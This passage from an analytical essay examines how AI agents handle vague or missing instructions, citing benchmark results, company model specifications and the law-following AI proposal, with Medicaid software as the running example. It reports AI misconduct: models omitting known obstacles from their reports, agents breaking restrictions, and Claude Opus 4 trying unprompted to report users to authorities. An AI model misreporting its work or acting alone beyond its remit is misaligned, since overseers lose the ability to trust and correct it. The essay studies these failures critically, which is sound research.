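An agent can also guess and report what it assumed. Reporting the assumption lowers L if someone can catch the mistake and undo it, though it doesn't make the guess more likely to be right. If a clear note reduces the loss in the first row from 50 to 10, the average loss from guessing falls to 2, and the agent should proceed. A note is much less useful once the program has mailed letters ending people's health coverage.

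The calculation leaves out whether the person who answers has the authority to decide what the law means. An official might reply within seconds that a missed court date counts as flight. The agent would then know what the official wants, but the official may not have that authority. For a question like this, the agent should also ask who can decide, and record whose answer it used.

Who bears the loss also matters. The official bears the loss of 5 from being interrupted, while a defendant or patient may bear most of L. Someone who needs working software by Friday might set L at 50, while a patient would set it at 1,000. If a developer trains a model mainly on users' ratings, the model may learn to avoid questions that annoy users, even when this harms other people.

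Finally, the agent has to notice that another reading exists. If it sees only one, it in effect sets q to 1 and won't ask, however large the possible loss.

### How agents handle missing information

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 computing tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a restriction was either ambiguous or missing. Context includes facts such as which data source is authoritative, and restrictions include files that the agent must not open. In one task, the complete instruction was to count the lines in a file, the ambiguous one was to produce a suitable summary, and the one with a missing goal named the file but not what to produce.

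The researchers paired five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. Three attempts at each version made 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any intended restriction. The last column shows estimated success if someone had fully answered the agents' questions.

| Problem with the instruction | Finished | Obeyed restrictions | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
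|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restriction ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restriction missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was unclear. When the instructions left out the restriction, they finished just as often but broke it almost every time. The zero in the bottom row is a harsh score, because the agents were never told about the restriction. A careful new employee might guess that a file of passwords is off limits, but could not guess every rule. The row above is more worrying, because the agents had some warning and still broke a restriction in more than half of the runs.

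Agents asked a question in only about one in seven of the runs with incomplete instructions, and they got no reply. To estimate how answers would have affected the results, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete version. For example, if an agent failed all ten runs but asked a question in three of them, and it succeeds 80% of the time with complete instructions, its estimated success rate would rise from 0% to 24%. The method is optimistic because real people often give partial answers.

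The estimated gain was large when the goal was missing and tiny when the restriction was missing. Judging by these gains, agents seem to have asked in about a third of the runs with a missing goal and about 4% of those with a missing restriction, assuming the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. This makes sense because an agent can hardly start without a goal but can proceed without knowing about a restriction. Likewise, an agent could write a working Medicaid program without learning of CMS's rule on missing claims.

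GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. A developer can therefore change how often an agent asks without retraining the model. Huang and colleagues did not test any Claude or GPT-6 models, so newer systems may do better.

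An agent can also ask too many questions. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test for data-science agents, measures how often an agent asks about ambiguous tasks and how often it asks about tasks that are already clear. An agent that always asked would score perfectly on the first measure but very badly on the second. Some of the tasks leave the prediction target ambiguous, the same choice CarCorp's team kept revising.

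*ClarEval* (2026) turns clear programming problems into vague ones. For example, "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string" becomes a request for a function that "finds a palindrome using the given string." The benchmark's prompt tells the agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, so the test can show whether an agent recognizes ambiguity and asks good questions when told to. It is weaker evidence of what the agent would do without that prompt.

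### When the report leaves out the problem

Reporting a guess makes it safer only if the report is complete. In November 2026, OpenAI found that in two tests its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

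Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit "known obstacles," which is worse than failing to notice them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception." The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

Suppose an official asks an agent for a program that exempts Medicaid members who have a listed diagnosis or a recent psychiatric hospital stay, but the file of hospital stays won't open. The agent uses the diagnoses alone and reports that the program is finished. Unless it adds a sentence about the file, the official has no reason to look for the people the program missed. Since OpenAI's added instructions helped, the official should tell the agent to list every missing input and failed step, and have someone compare that list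 with the program's logs.

### What companies tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes guidance on underspecified instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too freely, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can cause long delays, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that people can see and reverse. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action. If Claude can't do a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather Claude say so than get around a safeguard.

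OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec bases its other values on faithfulness to what people intend, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. This resembles inverse reward design, in which the instruction is strong evidence but not the whole objective. OpenAI writes in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills in routine gaps, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for people on consequential decisions. This is close to the recommendations in the table of costs, though it is a company's description of its own product.

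Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version for 2027.

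All three companies would want an agent to stop if it could finish a task only by bypassing a locked database. They differ more on refusal. Anthropic lets Claude decline work it considers wrong, as long as it declines openly rather than secretly doing a bad job. OpenAI relies more on boundaries the company sets, and Microsoft's draft puts the most weight on staying under human control.

These norms are less helpful for deciding who may define a legal term. Anthropic and OpenAI both rank the company, the developers who build on its models, and users to establish whose instructions take priority. But a Medicaid director and a temporary employee using the same program are both users. Only the director may have the authority to approve a list of diagnoses, and the agent may have no way to tell them apart. The state could fix this by giving the agent a list of named officials and the questions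 each can decide.

### Following a law that is itself vague

Another approach is to have AI agents obey the law even when their users want something else. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse to break them for anyone. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, partly because they could go to prison, and replacing them with perfectly obedient agents would remove that check.

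The proposal that AI agents follow the law is strongest when the law is clear. For example, an agent should not forge evidence, whoever requests it. In most of the cases that trouble builders, the law is less clear. An agent told to obey the speed limit would still have to decide what counts as one offense and whether to allow for hills, as the 52 programmers at West Point did. For a standard such as "clear and convincing evidence" of danger, an instruction to follow the law does not specify what evidence would meet the standard.

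Courts have ways of limiting the damage from vague law. He et al. point out that higher courts review judges' interpretations and that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too unclear to guide people. AI companies have no comparable system for the principles they train models on. Under a rule to "minimize harm," a model might count only physical injury as harm in one conversation and include damage to reputation in the next, and no later ruling would settle which reading is right.

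An agent could try to predict what a court would decide. The guess-or-ask calculation still applies, with q as the chance that a court would agree with the agent's reading. A 70% chance may be good enough for the wording of a form, but not for jailing someone. But the agent is still not a court, and its prediction gives the affected person no chance to argue back.

Law can also change during a project. An agent writing a state's Medicaid software in September 2026 should have treated CMS's added test for frailty as binding without assuming that it would survive the pending lawsuit. The agent could have made the test a separate setting that the state could turn off if the court struck it down.

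Taking too much initiative in enforcing norms is also dangerous. He et al. cite an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct that seemed "egregiously immoral," without being explicitly told to. An agent usually sees only a few files and messages, so it may mistake an authorized security test for a crime. Declining to help and telling the user why is safer than acting alone on a guess that someone is guilty.

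### Where the comparison with human builders breaks down

Much of the advice for human builders also applies to AI agents, since both can misinterpret "frail" and asking the responsible official could prevent the mistake in either case. But a contractor usually works for one agency at a time, while one model may write software for thirty. If the model always implements "disabling" as "has been in a hospital," that could become a national definition that no official adopted.

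Even a single model can interpret the same instruction differently each time it runs. In AM-Bench, the small DeepSeek model had the highest average success on incomplete tasks. Given three attempts at the same task with the same harness, it succeeded at least once 39.9% of the time, but all three times only 11.0% of the time. Two counties could therefore give the same model the same instruction and get different programs. An agency can run an important instruction several times and compare the assumptions in each program, which is an easy way to find questions for an official. Agreement between the programs proves little, though, because every run may miss the same problem.

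An AI agent could finish a benefits system before anyone has read its first message, whereas a human programmer might spend three weeks on it and mention a puzzling clause to a colleague. The agent could also send an official 60 questions in an afternoon, and the official would probably approve the later ones without much thought. It should group related questions and put those that affect the most people first.

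The biggest difference between a contractor and an AI agent is professional standing. A contractor can put a warning in writing, refuse to sign and perhaps take the matter outside the organization, and others may treat that as a professional's judgment. An AI agent holds no license and cannot be held personally liable. If it declines, a user can reword the request or switch to another model within a minute, and the next model may have no record of the refusal.

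An agency can make an AI agent's objections harder to ignore by saving every refusal and open question in a log that the user can't delete and a named official has to read. The agent can draft entries for the register of interpretive choices, but an official should approve them.
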